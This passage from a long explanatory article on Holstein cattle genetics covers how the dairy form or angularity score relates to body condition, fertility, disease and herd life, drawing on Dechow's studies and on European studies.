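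In the dissertation version, average body condition fell after calving and reached its lowest point on day 80 of the first lactation, day 62 of the second and day 68 of later ones. Dairy form rose over the same weeks and peaked on day 70 of the second lactation and day 73 of later ones, within about a week of the lowest body condition. Cows scored higher for dairy form when they were living off their reserves, whether because classifiers were looking at overall sharpness or because fat otherwise hid the gaps between the ribs.

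In the first lactation, dairy form peaked on day 113, about a month after body condition had reached its lowest point. Dechow attributes this to young cows still growing, since a longer cow may have more space between her ribs. Growth could also explain why dairy form rose from one lactation to the next by more than body condition fell. The curves therefore also give some evidence that dairy form reflects a cow's skeleton.

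These comparisons are mostly between different cows, since fewer than 5,000 had two or more records in the same lactation. The cows scored in the first month after a first calving were also a select group, because classifiers could decline to score an animal that had not recovered from calving. Their final scores averaged 79.4, compared with 76.5 for first-lactation cows scored later.

Dechow also used models that estimate a bull's genetic merit separately for each day of lactation. The genetic correlation between body condition and dairy form was −0.63 in the first two months, −0.72 in the fifth and sixth, and −0.61 from the ninth month on. The standard errors were 0.04 to 0.08, so the changes could be partly due to chance.

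Bulls ranked in much the same order regardless of when their daughters were scored. For both traits, the genetic correlation between scores at 30 and 50 months of age was 0.94. Between the two most distant points, the day of first calving and day 305 of the third lactation, the correlation was still 0.77 for body condition and 0.60 for dairy form.

The loss of body condition after calving was far less heritable than body condition itself. The heritability of the change over the first 70 days was 0.01 for body condition and 0.05 for dairy form, though Dechow thought his model might underestimate the figure for body condition. Breeders could therefore do little by selecting directly against the loss, but they could select for cows that were fatter in general. Those cows also seemed to lose less condition, as in Dechow's farm records. The genetic correlations were between −0.60 and −0.87, but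 estimates for a trait with a heritability of 0.01 are unreliable.

The paper accepted some preference for dairy form at shows or in classification, but not where breeders had reliable production records. Because other studies had linked thin, sharp cows with delayed pregnancy and disease, it advised breeders to choose bulls whose daughters gave a lot of milk but were low in dairy form.

Breeders could follow this advice only by selecting on dairy form, because the United States had no national evaluation of bulls for body condition. The correlation of −0.73 allows for cows with both open ribs and good fat cover, but breeders had no published figure to identify bulls that would sire them. In 2022, American classifiers were scoring body condition, but the country was still not sending bull figures for it to Interbull.

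### The international definition loses its openness

The World Holstein Friesian Federation (WHFF), which coordinates the scoring rules of national Holstein associations, has tried for two decades to separate angularity from fat. The first European list of 12 standard linear traits, in 1987, did not include angularity, according to WHFF's *History of Type Harmonisation or Linear Conformation Scoring* (2023).

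By 2005 it was a standard but disputed trait. WHFF's *International type evaluation of dairy cattle* (2005) acknowledges that people had "particularly questioned" its relevance, and defends it partly by citing its heritability of around 0.33, about the same as for milk production. But high heritability only means that classifiers were scoring something inherited, and thinness is inherited too. The federation answered the critics with a new definition that did not mention flesh and gave 80% of the weight to the angle and openness of the ribs and 20% to flatness of bone.

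A year later, ICAR's *Type Conformation Working Group* (2006) proposed both making body condition a standard trait and changing the definition of angularity. The two changes go together because classifiers no longer need angularity to describe fat once it has its own score. Battagin found that the genetic correlation between angularity and body condition weakened after Italy changed its definition of angularity in 2009.

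The federation's later updates, all titled *Progress of type harmonisation*, show how slowly other countries followed. Hamoen (2016) reports that when the Netherlands stopped scoring openness, the distance between the ribs, the average correlation of its angularity figures with other countries' fell from 0.78 in 2012 to 0.63 in 2014. Openness and the arch of the ribs were evidently different traits. At a 2016 workshop in Buenos Aires, the federation settled on the present definition, which ICAR shares and which covers the spring (arch) and angle of the ribs but not openness. The federation told classifiers to score angularity independently of body condition, aiming for a correlation of 0.0 between the two.

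The old name no longer fitted. When classifiers discussed a new one in 2018, "dairy capacity" got more votes than "spring and angle of ribs" (de Jong, 2020). Supporters of "dairy capacity" reasoned that a cow with well-sprung, slanting ribs has a roomier chest and so gives more milk. The working group later preferred "rib structure", which de Jong (2022) calls a neutral name.

The current text, in de Jong (2026), keeps the 2016 definition but still labels the top of the scale "very angular". The federation now expects the trait to have a phenotypic correlation of about −0.15 with body condition. The two scores would then share about 2% of their variation, compared with 19% for the American scores of 1997 to 2000.

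Countries still agree more on body condition than on rib structure. In December 2025, the average genetic correlation between countries was 0.88 for body condition and 0.71 for rib structure, which was lower than in 2001. One reason is that some countries score a different trait. In a survey at the federation's 2026 workshop, four countries, including the United States and Canada, said they did not apply the international definition. The United States and Canada still count openness or use their own definition. The American trait is therefore still closer to the one Dechow studied than to the international standard.

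## Sharp cows and delayed pregnancy

A dairy cow starts giving milk when she calves, and most farmers want each cow to calve about once a year. Pregnancy lasts a little over nine months, so she has to conceive again within about 85 days of calving. American geneticists measure the time from calving to conception, called days open. British geneticists often use calving interval, the time from one calving to the next, because British farmers must record calvings but often don't report inseminations. The two measures differ mainly by the length of the pregnancy.

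### Days open in 159,700 cows

Dechow and colleagues matched American classifiers' scores from 1997 to 2000 with US Department of Agriculture records of milk yield and days open up to the end of 2002. The data covered 159,700 daughters of 1,165 bulls, about 137 each, and 72% of the cows were in their first lactation. Like the department's own evaluations, the study counted anything over 250 days open as 250. This cap keeps a few cows that took a year to conceive from dominating the results, but it would also hide some of the harm if sharp cows were common among them.

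| Trait | Genetic correlation with days open | Phenotypic correlation with days open |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy form | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Milk yield | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Body condition score | −0.30 | −0.07 |

Bulls that sired open-ribbed daughters also tended to sire daughters that conceived late. Late conception had a higher genetic correlation with dairy form than with milk yield, which geneticists more often blamed for poor fertility. The standard errors of the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.06, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them.

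To convert the 0.48 into days, one needs the genetic standard deviation of days open. European studies offer a substitute. Pryce, Coffey and colleagues (2002), in *Genetic Relationships Between Calving Interval and Body Condition Score Conditional on Milk*, estimated a genetic standard deviation of about 7 days for calving interval in British Holsteins, and Veerkamp and colleagues (2001) estimated 9 days in the Netherlands. If American cows vary about as much, one genetic standard deviation more dairy form, or about 3.2 points on the 50-point scale, goes with

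0.48 × 7 = 3.4 days to 0.48 × 9 = 4.3 days

of extra delay. A bull passes on only half of his genetic value, so the daughters of a bull one standard deviation sharper than average would take about two days longer to conceive than the daughters of an average bull. Two days is little for one cow, but the delay tends to recur after each calving, and the bull's sons pass on part of it.

### Why farmers could hardly see it

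The correlation between dairy form and days open that a farmer could observe in the cows themselves, rather than in their genetic values, was only 0.09. Genes contribute about half of that (0.48 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05), and non-genetic influences on both traits contribute the rest.

Calving intervals in the British data had a phenotypic standard deviation of about 45 days. If American days open varied as much, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that a cow one standard deviation sharper than her herdmate took about 4 days longer to conceive, on average (0.09 × 45). Cows come into heat about every three weeks, so a farmer who misses one heat delays conception by about five times as long. Of two cows picked at random, the sharper one would take longer to conceive about 53 times in 100. A farmer would need records from nearly 1,000 cows to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this weak. Among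 cows with the same milk yield, the correlation would fall to 0.03.

Geneticists can see the link because averaging over a bull's many daughters largely cancels out the effects of missed heats, infections and bad luck. With 137 daughters, a bull's figure has a reliability of 0.90 for dairy form and 0.58 for days open. The correlation between the two figures should then be about 0.48 × √(0.90 × 0.58) = 0.35, roughly four times what a farmer would find among his cows.

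Comparing farms could even suggest the opposite. Pryce and colleagues cite a study by Röxström and colleagues (2001) in which higher-yielding herds also had better fertility. Good managers can get both, although the cows with the highest genetic merit for milk in such a herd probably still conceive later than the others. A breeder visiting a well-run farm full of sharp, productive cows would have had little reason to suspect that their genes delayed pregnancy.

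### Dairy form as an early warning

A new bull's daughters receive dairy form scores before many of them have fertility records, because a cow's days open become known only late in the lactation or at her next calving. Dechow and colleagues asked how well dairy form alone could predict the daughters' days open.

The reliability of predicting a bull's genetic merit for days open from his daughters' dairy form is the squared genetic correlation between the two traits times the reliability of his figure for dairy form. For a bull with ten daughters, this is 0.48² × 10/(10 + 15) = 0.09. Using the ten daughters' actual records of days open gives 10/(10 + 99), which is also 0.09. With fewer than ten daughters, dairy form predicts a bull's genetic merit for days open better than the daughters' records of days open do.

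The advantage is gone by 200 daughters, when records of days open give a reliability of 0.67, compared with 0.21 for dairy form, 0.14 for milk yield and 0.08 for body condition. No number of daughters could raise the figure for dairy form above 0.48², or 0.23.

The study also looked at 19 recently tested bulls that ranked high on the Holstein association's index. On average they had 55 daughters scored for dairy form but only 27 with fertility records. One bull had 52 daughters scored and only 4 with fertility records. Adding dairy form would have raised the average reliability of the bulls' fertility figures from 0.44 to 0.50. Body condition alone would have added only 0.02, and practically nothing if dairy form was already included.

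A buyer of semen from a new bull could have expected the bull's daughters to conceive somewhat more slowly if his figure for dairy form was high. But the type score counted dairy form in a cow's favor, which gave the buyer a reason to pay more for the same bull.

### Canada, Britain, Ireland and Brazil

Dadati and colleagues (1986), whom Dechow and colleagues cite, had already found a similar link in Canadian Holsteins that classifiers scored between 1976 and 1983. The genetic correlations with calving interval were 0.43 for "dairyness" and 0.38 for dairy character. The Canadian classifiers worked two decades before the American ones and used different scores, so the link can't be an artifact of how Americans scored dairy form in the late 1990s. The Canadian paper appeared eight years before the 1994 scorecard, which kept dairy character at 20 points.

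In Britain, *The genetic relationship between calving interval, body condition score and linear type* (Pryce, 2000) estimated a genetic correlation of 0.47 between angularity and calving interval, almost the same as the American figure. The data included 44,672 first-lactation cows with type scores, of which 19,042 also had a calving interval. The abstract gives the correlation between body condition and calving interval as −0.49, but later papers, including one by Pryce, cite it as −0.40.

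Berry, Buckley and colleagues (2005), in *Dairy cattle breeding objectives combining production and non-production traits*, followed cows in 80 spring-calving Irish herds. These herds mostly graze, so farmers want the cows to conceive within a short breeding season. Five classifiers scored 2,256 first-lactation cows. Genetically more angular cows tended to be first inseminated later after calving (genetic correlation 0.37) and were less likely to be pregnant 63 days after the breeding season began (−0.48). Angularity was also correlated with more inseminations per cow (0.26) and fewer pregnancies from the first one (−0.24), but the standard errors of these two estimates, 0.17 and 0.22, are too large to rule out zero.

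Other admired features besides sharpness were linked to poor fertility in Ireland. Tall cows received their first insemination early but were less likely to conceive from it (the genetic correlation was −0.64). Body depth and rump width had even stronger unfavorable correlations with first-insemination pregnancy. A scorecard that gave no points for angularity could still have harmed fertility by favoring big cows.

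A Brazilian study was too imprecise to show whether angular cows there are as fertile as the rest. Almeida, Kern and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic associations between reproductive and linear-type traits of Holstein cows in Brazil*, estimated a genetic correlation of only 0.04 between angularity and calving interval, with a standard error of 0.26. Plausible values therefore run from about −0.5 to 0.5, a range that includes the American and British estimates. For angularity and the time from calving to conception, they estimated a correlation of 0.31, with a standard error of 0.28. They also estimated a correlation of −0.54 between final score and calving interval, which would mean that cows with high scores calved again sooner, but the standard error was 0.28.

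### From lost fat to late ovulation

Days open depends on farmers' decisions as well as cows' fertility. A farmer may delay inseminating a cow that is milking heavily, or keep trying to breed a good-looking cow long after he would have sold a plain one. If farmers often treated sharp cows this way, bulls with sharp daughters would seem to sire less fertile cows even if those daughters had normal fertility.

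Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring progesterone in milk. After a cow ovulates, the emptied follicle in her ovary turns into a corpus luteum, a gland that secretes progesterone, and the level in her milk rises within about five days. The interval from calving to this first rise, called commencement of luteal activity, shows when her ovaries began working again and doesn't depend on when the farmer inseminates her. Its heritability is 0.16 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.05 for calving interval or days open.

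Oldenbroek, Veerkamp and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic Correlation Between Days Until Start of Luteal Activity and Milk Yield*, directly measured the energy balance of 622 first-lactation cows for 15 weeks, along with their milk yield and weight. The cows could eat as much as they wanted. The researchers also tested the milk of 329 of these cows and 91 others for progesterone twice a week. Cows with a genetic tendency to better energy balance, higher weight or faster weight gain ovulated earlier, and these traits had genetic correlations between −0.40 and −0.80 with days until ovulation. Cows with a genetic tendency to give more milk ovulated later, with a correlation of 0.51.

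Dechow and colleagues cite the energy balance correlation once as 0.60 and once as −0.60. The negative sign is correct, because a cow with a larger energy deficit starts cycling later. They also give −0.49 as the correlation after adjustment for milk yield, but the original abstract reports that figure for feed intake. The difference matters little here, since if two similar cows give the same amount of milk, the one that eats more has the smaller deficit.

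In *The genetic relationship between commencement of luteal activity and calving interval*, Royal, Pryce and colleagues (2002) linked the delay to a lack of visible fat. They estimated a genetic correlation of −0.84 between body condition and the time to luteal activity in British cows, compared with −0.25 to 0.15 for linear traits that describe body structure. They inferred all these figures from bulls' evaluations instead of estimating them from both traits together, so −0.84 may overstate the link.

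The likely mechanism starts with the energy deficit after calving. A cow in deficit releases less of the hormone that makes a follicle ripen and ovulate, and her blood carries less insulin, which also helps follicles grow. Butler and colleagues (1981) found that cows ovulated on average 10 days after the deficit was at its worst. A cow whose deficit grows for longer would therefore be later to ovulate, come into heat and receive her first insemination.

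Cows can also be late to show signs of heat, even when they ovulate on time. Harrison and colleagues (1990), also cited by Dechow and colleagues, compared cows bred for high yield with cows of average merit. The high-yielding cows had larger deficits but didn't ovulate significantly later. But they first showed visible signs of heat after 66 days, compared with 43 for the others. A farmer who relies on those signs would have inseminated them about three weeks later than the others, even though they were already ovulating.

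A rough calculation also suggests that thinness lengthens the calving interval in more than one way. Royal and colleagues put the genetic correlation between luteal activity and calving interval at 0.36. If thinness lengthened the interval only by postponing ovulation, the correlation between body condition and calving interval would be about −0.84 × 0.36 = −0.30. The British estimates are stronger, between −0.40 and −0.49, so thin cows probably also lose time after they start ovulating.

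Thin cows seem to get pregnant later mostly because they are first inseminated later, and less because they need more inseminations. Across the studies that Dechow and colleagues collected, the genetic correlation between body condition and days to first insemination was between −0.76 and −0.37, while the correlation with the number of inseminations per pregnancy was between −0.42 and −0.03.

Bastin and Gengler report that the relationship between body condition and fertility usually isn't linear, and that cows that are too fat before calving also have reproductive disorders. A genetic correlation measures only a linear relationship. It may be a fair guide for a breed that has become thin, but if breeders kept selecting for fatter cows, fertility would eventually stop improving and might begin to decline.

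### Fat, ribs or milk

Sharp cows are thinner and give more milk than others, and either difference could explain why they conceive late. Dechow and colleagues therefore repeated their estimates after adjusting for milk yield, body condition and dairy form:

| Correlation with days open | Unadjusted | Adjusted for milk | Adjusted for body condition | Adjusted for dairy form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
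| Dairy form | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 | |
| Body condition score | −0.30 | −0.24 | | 0.00 |
| Milk yield | 0.38 | | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Among cows with equal yields, then, those with a genetic tendency to sharpness still conceived later. The authors made the adjustment with each cow's observed milk yield, which reflects her feed and health as well as her genes. One can instead adjust with the genetic correlations alone. If r₁₂ is the correlation between dairy form and days open, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with milk, the adjusted correlation is

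(r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

With 0.48, 0.49 and 0.38, this gives 0.29/0.81 = 0.36, close to the published 0.38.

Milk yield explained more of the link between thinness and delayed pregnancy in Britain. When Pryce and colleagues adjusted for genetic differences in yield, the correlation between body condition and calving interval fell from −0.48 to −0.22. Their genetic correlation between milk yield and calving interval was 0.67, higher than most other estimates, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. A higher correlation leaves less of the delay for thinness to explain, so the estimated effect of thinness depends partly on which milk correlation is used.

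The zero for body condition is more surprising. Body condition score is the better validated measure of fat, so if lack of fat delays pregnancy, one would expect dairy form to add little once body condition is accounted for, rather than the reverse. Noise in the scores doesn't explain the result, because the same calculation with genetic correlations gives 0.40 for dairy form after adjusting for body condition and only 0.08 for body condition after adjusting for dairy form.

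Dechow and colleagues suggest that dairy form reflects fat that a score of the pelvis misses, including internal fat. Or sharpness may indicate a tendency to put energy into milk instead of body tissue, which a single look at the pelvis wouldn't reveal.

Elsewhere, dairy form was not clearly more closely related to fertility than body condition was. In Britain, angularity and body condition had about equally strong correlations with calving interval. In Ireland, body condition was more closely related to the time of first insemination (−0.53, compared with 0.37 for angularity), while angularity was more closely related to pregnancy by day 63 (−0.48, compared with 0.35 for body condition). The genetic correlation between the two scores in Ireland was −0.84, so they largely reflected the same inherited differences.

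Feeding cows to make them fatter might not have helped them get pregnant sooner. In the British data, the environmental correlation between body condition and calving interval was practically zero, so cows that were fat because of their feed or care conceived no sooner than others. But Pryce and colleagues warn that classifiers scored each cow only once per lactation. A single score can't show how much fat a cow had lost since calving, which may matter more than how much she had left.

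### How much of the decline came from scoring

Cows became less fertile during the years when judges and classifiers rewarded sharpness. Abdallah and McDaniel (2000) estimated that selection for yield had added 1.1 days open per year in five North Carolina experimental herds between 1980 and 1993, or about 14 days in all. In Ireland, the average calving interval grew from 389 days in 1993 to 395 in 1999.

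Dechow and colleagues conclude that most of the unfavorable relationship between milk and fertility is probably due to the higher dairy form, or sharpness, of cows with high genetic merit for yield. Differences in genetic merit for milk accounted for 14.4% of the genetic variation in days open (0.38²) before adjustment for dairy form, but only 4.8% (0.22²) afterward.

The genetic correlation fell by about 40%, from 0.38 to 0.22, while its square fell by two-thirds. The correlated response is proportional to the correlation itself, so the squares overstate the drop in days. If breeders had selected for milk and held dairy form constant, the genetic correlations imply that each unit of progress in milk would have added about half as many days open.

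Even that half doesn't measure the effect of scoring, because selection for yield makes cows sharper on its own. Adjusting for dairy form removes this sharpness along with any that breeders added because they liked the look. The drop from 14.4% to 4.8% could have been the same if all breeders had ignored type and selected only for milk.

A breeding experiment at the Langhill research herd in Scotland shows that selecting for milk is enough to make cows thinner. Since 1973, researchers there had chosen bulls for either high or average genetic merit for milk fat plus protein, without selecting the two lines differently for looks. Pryce, Coffey and Simm, in *The relationship between body condition score and reproductive performance*, followed 534 of the cows that calved between 1988 and 1999. The high-merit cows tended to be thinner and to lose more condition than the average line, and losing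 one point of condition harmed their fertility more.

Thinness also explains only part of what selection for milk does to fertility. Pryce and colleagues calculated what would happen if British breeders selected for milk alone, using bulls with 100 daughters each. For each standard deviation of selection, yield would rise by 768 kg, calving interval would lengthen by 4.46 days, and body condition would fall by 0.41 points on the nine-point scale. If breeders instead kept body condition constant, yield would rise by 653 kg and calving interval would lengthen by 3.20 days. Some of that improvement comes from the smaller gain in milk. Per 1,000 kg of extra milk, calving interval would lengthen by 4.9 days instead of 5.8, a reduction of about a sixth. The American calculation with dairy form gave a reduction of half, so the share of the harm that goes with leanness is very uncertain.

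The same paper states that past emphasis on angularity or dairy character worsened the harm from selection for yield. The correlations make the direction of this effect plausible, but the paper didn't measure how much sharper the preference had made the cows.

If breeders had made cows one genetic standard deviation sharper than selection for milk alone would have done, the American correlations imply that days open would have risen by 0.39 genetic standard deviations, or 2.7 to 3.5 days, with milk merit held constant. Half a standard deviation of extra sharpness, about 1.6 points of dairy form, would have added between one and two days. To produce the 14-day increase estimated in North Carolina, breeders would have had to raise the average cow's dairy form score by about 13 to 17 points on the 50-point scale, on top of the rise that came from selecting for milk.

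Such a large change in taste alone is hard to believe. The preference for sharp cows probably contributed a little to the fertility decline, and selection for yield contributed much more. This estimate assumes that the correlations stayed the same for decades and that the European standard deviations apply to American cows. It also treats selection for milk as independent of looks, though some farmers chose sharp cows to get more milk before they had good milk records.

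Selecting for final score probably did less harm than selecting for dairy form itself, because it raised dairy form only about a third as much.

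## Sharp cows and disease in American and Danish treatment records

Geneticists can study fertility from calving dates, but to study disease they need a record of each treatment. *Genetic selection for reduced health treatment costs in Holstein cows* (Donnelly, Hazel and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Scandinavia only veterinarians may treat sick cows, and they enter every treatment in a national database. American farmers treat many cases themselves and don't have to report them. When Dechow finished his dissertation in 2003, the United States had no central system for collecting these records.

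Disease studies need many records because the heritabilities are low. Denmark's national evaluations put them at 0.05 or less for every disease trait. At 0.05, a bull needs 79 daughters with records for his evaluation to reach a reliability of 0.5. A national database can supply that many daughters for hundreds of bulls, far more than a handful of cooperating farms could. American geneticists therefore turned to Denmark and Sweden to find out whether sharp cows fell ill more often.

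### Half-sisters on two continents

Some Holstein bulls have daughters in both the United States and Scandinavia. Classifiers had scored the American daughters for dairy form, and veterinarians had recorded the Scandinavian daughters' illnesses. In *Genetic correlations among protein yield, productive life, and type traits*, Rogers and colleagues (1999) compared these records for 88 bulls with daughters in Denmark and 83 with daughters in Sweden.

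On a single farm, poor feed can make a cow both thin and ill, and an illness can make her thin before the classifier arrives. Comparing half-sisters in different countries largely avoids both problems, because a Danish cow's illness can't change how her American half-sister looks, and the two don't share feed. If bulls with sharp American daughters also have sickly Danish daughters, the likely reason is the genes that both groups inherited from their fathers. Some bias remains, because a bull whose daughters are prone to illness everywhere will have had a few American daughters that were ill, and therefore thin, on the day of scoring. Most of these diseases affect only a small percentage of cows, so this should matter little.

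Because the evaluations aren't perfectly reliable, the correlation between them is lower than the genetic correlation. The researchers corrected for this as follows:

genetic correlation ≈ correlation between evaluations / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Rogers, Banos and colleagues (1998) had already used the method for udder health in *Genetic Correlations Among Somatic Cell Scores, Productive Life, and Type Traits*, and one of their results tests it. They compared American and Scandinavian evaluations for the number of white blood cells in milk, a sign of udder infection. The evaluations measure nearly the same trait, so the correlation should be close to 1. Ignoring the sign, which depends only on how each country sets up its scale, the correlation was 0.87 with Denmark and 0.99 with Sweden.

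The method also has weaknesses. Bulls with daughters in several countries are a highly selected group. The division magnifies chance errors along with real correlations, and can even give a correlation above 1.

In the 1999 comparison, dairy form was the only American type trait clearly related to disease. Its genetic correlations with the disease groups ranged from 0.34 to 0.73, where a positive figure means more disease in sharper cows. The published figures are negative because healthier daughters score higher in the Scandinavian evaluations. Correlations for the other type traits were around zero. After adjustment for the bulls' genetic merit for milk, the correlations for dairy form fell to 0.10 to 0.53, so milk yield explained part of the link and, for some diseases, perhaps most of it.

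Hansen and colleagues (2002), whom Dechow cites, studied the question entirely within Denmark. They estimated a genetic correlation of 0.41 between dairy character, their name for the Danish trait, and all diseases other than mastitis (inflammation of the udder). Adjusting for protein yield lowered the correlation only to 0.39. Danish classifiers had scored the cows, so the link doesn't depend on the American way of scoring.

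### Displaced stomachs in American herds

Dechow also used American records from Genex, an artificial insemination cooperative. Genex had tested 54 young bulls for immune function and collected records of disease treatments from herds with their daughters between 1994 and 1999. After editing, he had 5,872 cows by 408 bulls. Only 159 of these cows had a body score of their own, but all 5,872 had at least 20 half-sisters that classifiers had scored for body condition.

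One of the diseases was displaced abomasum. The abomasum is the last of a cow's four stomach compartments. In the weeks after calving, it can fill with gas and float out of place, and she stops eating. Guard (2008), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, put the total cost of a case at $494. Dechow also analyzed metabolic diseases as a group, including displaced abomasum, ketosis, fatty liver, milk fever and several digestive problems.

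| Disease | Cows with a recorded case | Genetic correlation with dairy form | Genetic correlation with body condition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic disease | 3.0% | 0.71 | −0.78 |
| Displaced abomasum | 1.9% | 0.52 | −0.72 |
| Foot disease | 1.4% | 0.21 | no estimate |
| Mastitis | 8.7% | −0.03 | 0.14 |

The first two rows suggest that bulls with sharp, thin daughters also had daughters with more metabolic disease. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much more. With a frequency of 1.9% and Dechow's heritability of 0.052, the genetic standard deviation of displaced abomasum is

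√(0.019 × 0.981 × 0.052) = 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. One genetic standard deviation more dairy form would then go with 0.52 × 3.1 = 1.6 points more displaced abomasum. Daughters inherit half of this from their father, so about 2.7% of a sharp bull's daughters would have a displaced abomasum, compared with 1.9% of an average bull's. That is a large relative increase, but a farmer milking 100 cows would see less than one extra case a year.

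The estimates are very uncertain, with standard errors for the genetic correlations ranging from 0.18 to 0.66. Even with the smallest standard error, the correlation of 0.52 for displaced abomasum could plausibly be anything from 0.17 to 0.87. The percentages imply only about 110 cows with a displaced abomasum and 80 with foot disease. The two strong results, for displaced abomasum and metabolic disease, also overlap, since displaced abomasum made up most of the metabolic cases.

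Some illnesses were missing from the records, which usually included a case only if a veterinarian treated the cow. Dechow had to assume that herdmates without a recorded treatment were healthy. If illnesses went unrecorded equally often in sharp and round cows, this would mainly make the estimates less precise. But the estimates could be biased if farmers called the veterinarian sooner for the cows they admired.

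Mastitis, the most common disease in the data, had no clear relation to dairy form and was more closely related to the udder itself. Rogers and colleagues found in 1998 that American bulls whose daughters had shallow udders, held high above the hocks, tended to have daughters with less mastitis in Denmark (a correlation of 0.45) and Sweden (0.52). Bulls with high final scores also had daughters with somewhat less mastitis, at least in Sweden, probably because the score rewards good udders. The scorecard's points for udders therefore probably helped cows' health.

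### Thin cows and bad feet in Denmark

For his own comparison with Denmark, Dechow kept bulls with reasonably reliable figures in both countries, which left 71 bulls for diseases in the first lactation, 68 in the second and 56 in the third. These are the approximate genetic correlations:

| Danish disease group | American score | Lactation 1 | Lactation 2 | Lactation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic and digestive | Dairy form | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
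| | Body condition | −0.36 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| Foot and leg | Dairy form | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| | Body condition | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reproductive | Dairy form | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| | Body condition | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Dairy form had a statistically significant correlation with foot and leg disease in all three lactations, but with metabolic and digestive disease only in the first. Body condition had a significant correlation only with metabolic and digestive disease, and only in the first and third lactations.

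Higher yield explains little of this, because the correlations hardly changed when Dechow adjusted for the bulls' genetic merit for protein yield. Before correction for reliability, the correlation between dairy form and foot and leg disease was between 0.31 and 0.33 across the three lactations, and the adjustment changed each figure by at most 0.02. The correlation with metabolic and digestive disease in the first lactation even rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

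Lack of fat is a better explanation for the metabolic diseases. When Dechow adjusted for body condition, the correlation between dairy form and metabolic disease in Denmark fell from 0.30 to 0.20 in the first lactation and to almost zero in the other two. He attributed this to a larger energy deficit after calving in thin cows. The American figures fit this explanation less well, because the correlation was still 0.60 after adjusting for body condition.

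Dechow found that sharp cows were thin whether classifiers or farmers scored their body condition. Dairy form had a genetic correlation of −0.72 with the classifiers' body condition scores and −0.75 with scores that farmers and their consultants had given to 26,498 cows. The link therefore did not arise only because the same classifier scored both traits on the same visit.

Thinness doesn't explain the sharp cows' foot and leg disease. Body condition was barely related to it, and adjusting for body condition left the disease's correlation with dairy form at 0.30 to 0.35. Dechow suggested that leg shape might be responsible, because cows with high dairy form also tended to have more bend in the hock and a slightly lower foot angle. If he was right, feeding or breeding sharp cows to carry more fat would protect them from ketosis but do little for their feet.

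The 1999 comparison found correlations between 0.61 and 0.64 for dairy form and reproductive diseases, such as uterine infections and ovarian cysts, but Dechow found correlations no higher than 0.16. Both studies used Danish evaluations and a similar number of bulls. Dechow reports the difference but doesn't explain it.

The agreement among the three Danish studies is also weaker evidence than it appears. All three used Danish treatment records, and the two transatlantic comparisons, both of which Rogers worked on, probably included many of the same bulls.

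### Later American records

Dechow's chapter appeared as a journal article in 2004, titled *Correlations among body condition scores from various sources, dairy form* (Dechow, Rogers and colleagues). Donnelly and colleagues cite the article for an even higher genetic correlation, 0.85, between dairy form and all diseases combined in American herds.

A larger American study published the same year found weaker links. In *Genetic selection for health traits using producer-recorded data. II. Genetic correlations* (2004), Zwald and colleagues used farmers' herd management software records on 161,622 cows in 646 herds, about 27 times as many cows as in Dechow's study. The records covered displaced abomasum, ketosis, mastitis, lameness, ovarian cysts and uterine infection. Correlations between bulls' evaluations for these disorders and for existing traits, including type, were low.

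But the authors warned that unreliable health evaluations may have biased these correlations. If the true genetic correlation between dairy form and a disease were 0.50, and the bulls' evaluations had a reliability of 0.9 for dairy form and 0.3 for the disease, the correlation between the evaluations would be only 0.50 × √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.26. A low correlation between evaluations therefore neither supports nor rules out a moderate genetic link.

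The study by Donnelly and colleagues challenges Dechow's results more directly. Eight well-run Minnesota herds recorded every treatment in the same way from 2008 to 2015, and the researchers assigned a cost to each type of treatment. For 2,214 cows in their first lactation, the genetic correlation between dairy form and total health cost was −0.23, with a standard error of 0.18. The correlation was −0.21 for metabolic disease and −0.07 for displaced abomasum. None of these correlations differs significantly from zero, but all have the opposite sign to Dechow's.

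Chance could explain why the two studies differ on displaced abomasum, but it is a less convincing explanation for metabolic disease, where Dechow's 0.71 and the Minnesota −0.21 are more than two standard errors apart. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that they missed a real link because evaluators scored each cow only once, about a month after calving, when the cows varied little. But dairy form had a heritability of 0.28 in these herds, as high as in other studies, so the scores did distinguish between the daughters of different bulls.

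The choice of bulls may matter more. The Minnesota farmers were asked to use only bulls in the top 10% for Net Merit, an American index of lifetime profit. A sharp bull whose daughters often fell ill would have had trouble making that list unless his daughters were outstanding in other ways. Among the bulls that did, sharpness could have little relation to disease even if sharper cows fell ill more often in the breed as a whole.

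In the same herds, higher milk yield did go with higher total health cost, with a genetic correlation of 0.44. Becker and colleagues (2012), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, tested the effect of large size, another feature that breeders admired, by comparing Holsteins that researchers had bred for large or small bodies. Health care cost 30% more for the large cows, and in their first lactation they had 2.6 times as many displaced abomasums. None of these studies reports a similar experiment on dairy form, so the evidence linking sharpness to disease is correlational. It is strongest for foot and leg disease in Denmark and fairly good for metabolic disease in young cows.

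On this evidence, Dechow wrote in 2003 that classification might have to give dairy form less weight in the final score, because rewarding it could lead breeders to choose less healthy cows. He also saw a practical reason to publish bull figures for body condition, even though they might add little to the figures for dairy form. Farmers might be more willing to select for fatter cows than for lower dairy form, since lower dairy form would reduce their cows' scores.

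## Whether sharp cows leave the herd earlier

The evidence on whether sharp cows leave the herd earlier is weaker than the evidence on fertility, and some of it suggests that they stay longer. They might be expected to leave earlier because farmers often get rid of cows that fail to conceive or fall ill. The question is hard to answer partly because dairy cows seldom die of old age. *Analysis of Longevity Traits in Holstein Cattle* (Hu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) puts a cow's natural lifespan at about 20 years and her productive life at less than 4.5. How long she stays depends on what the farmer wants from her as well as on her health.

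### Actual and functional longevity

Actual herd life is the time from a cow's first calving until she leaves the herd for any reason. Functional longevity is the same time adjusted for her milk yield, so that culling for low yield doesn't count. Sharp cows can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as in this invented example of 100 sharp and 100 round cows:

| | High yield | Low yield | All |
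|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sharp cows | 75 | 25 | 100 |
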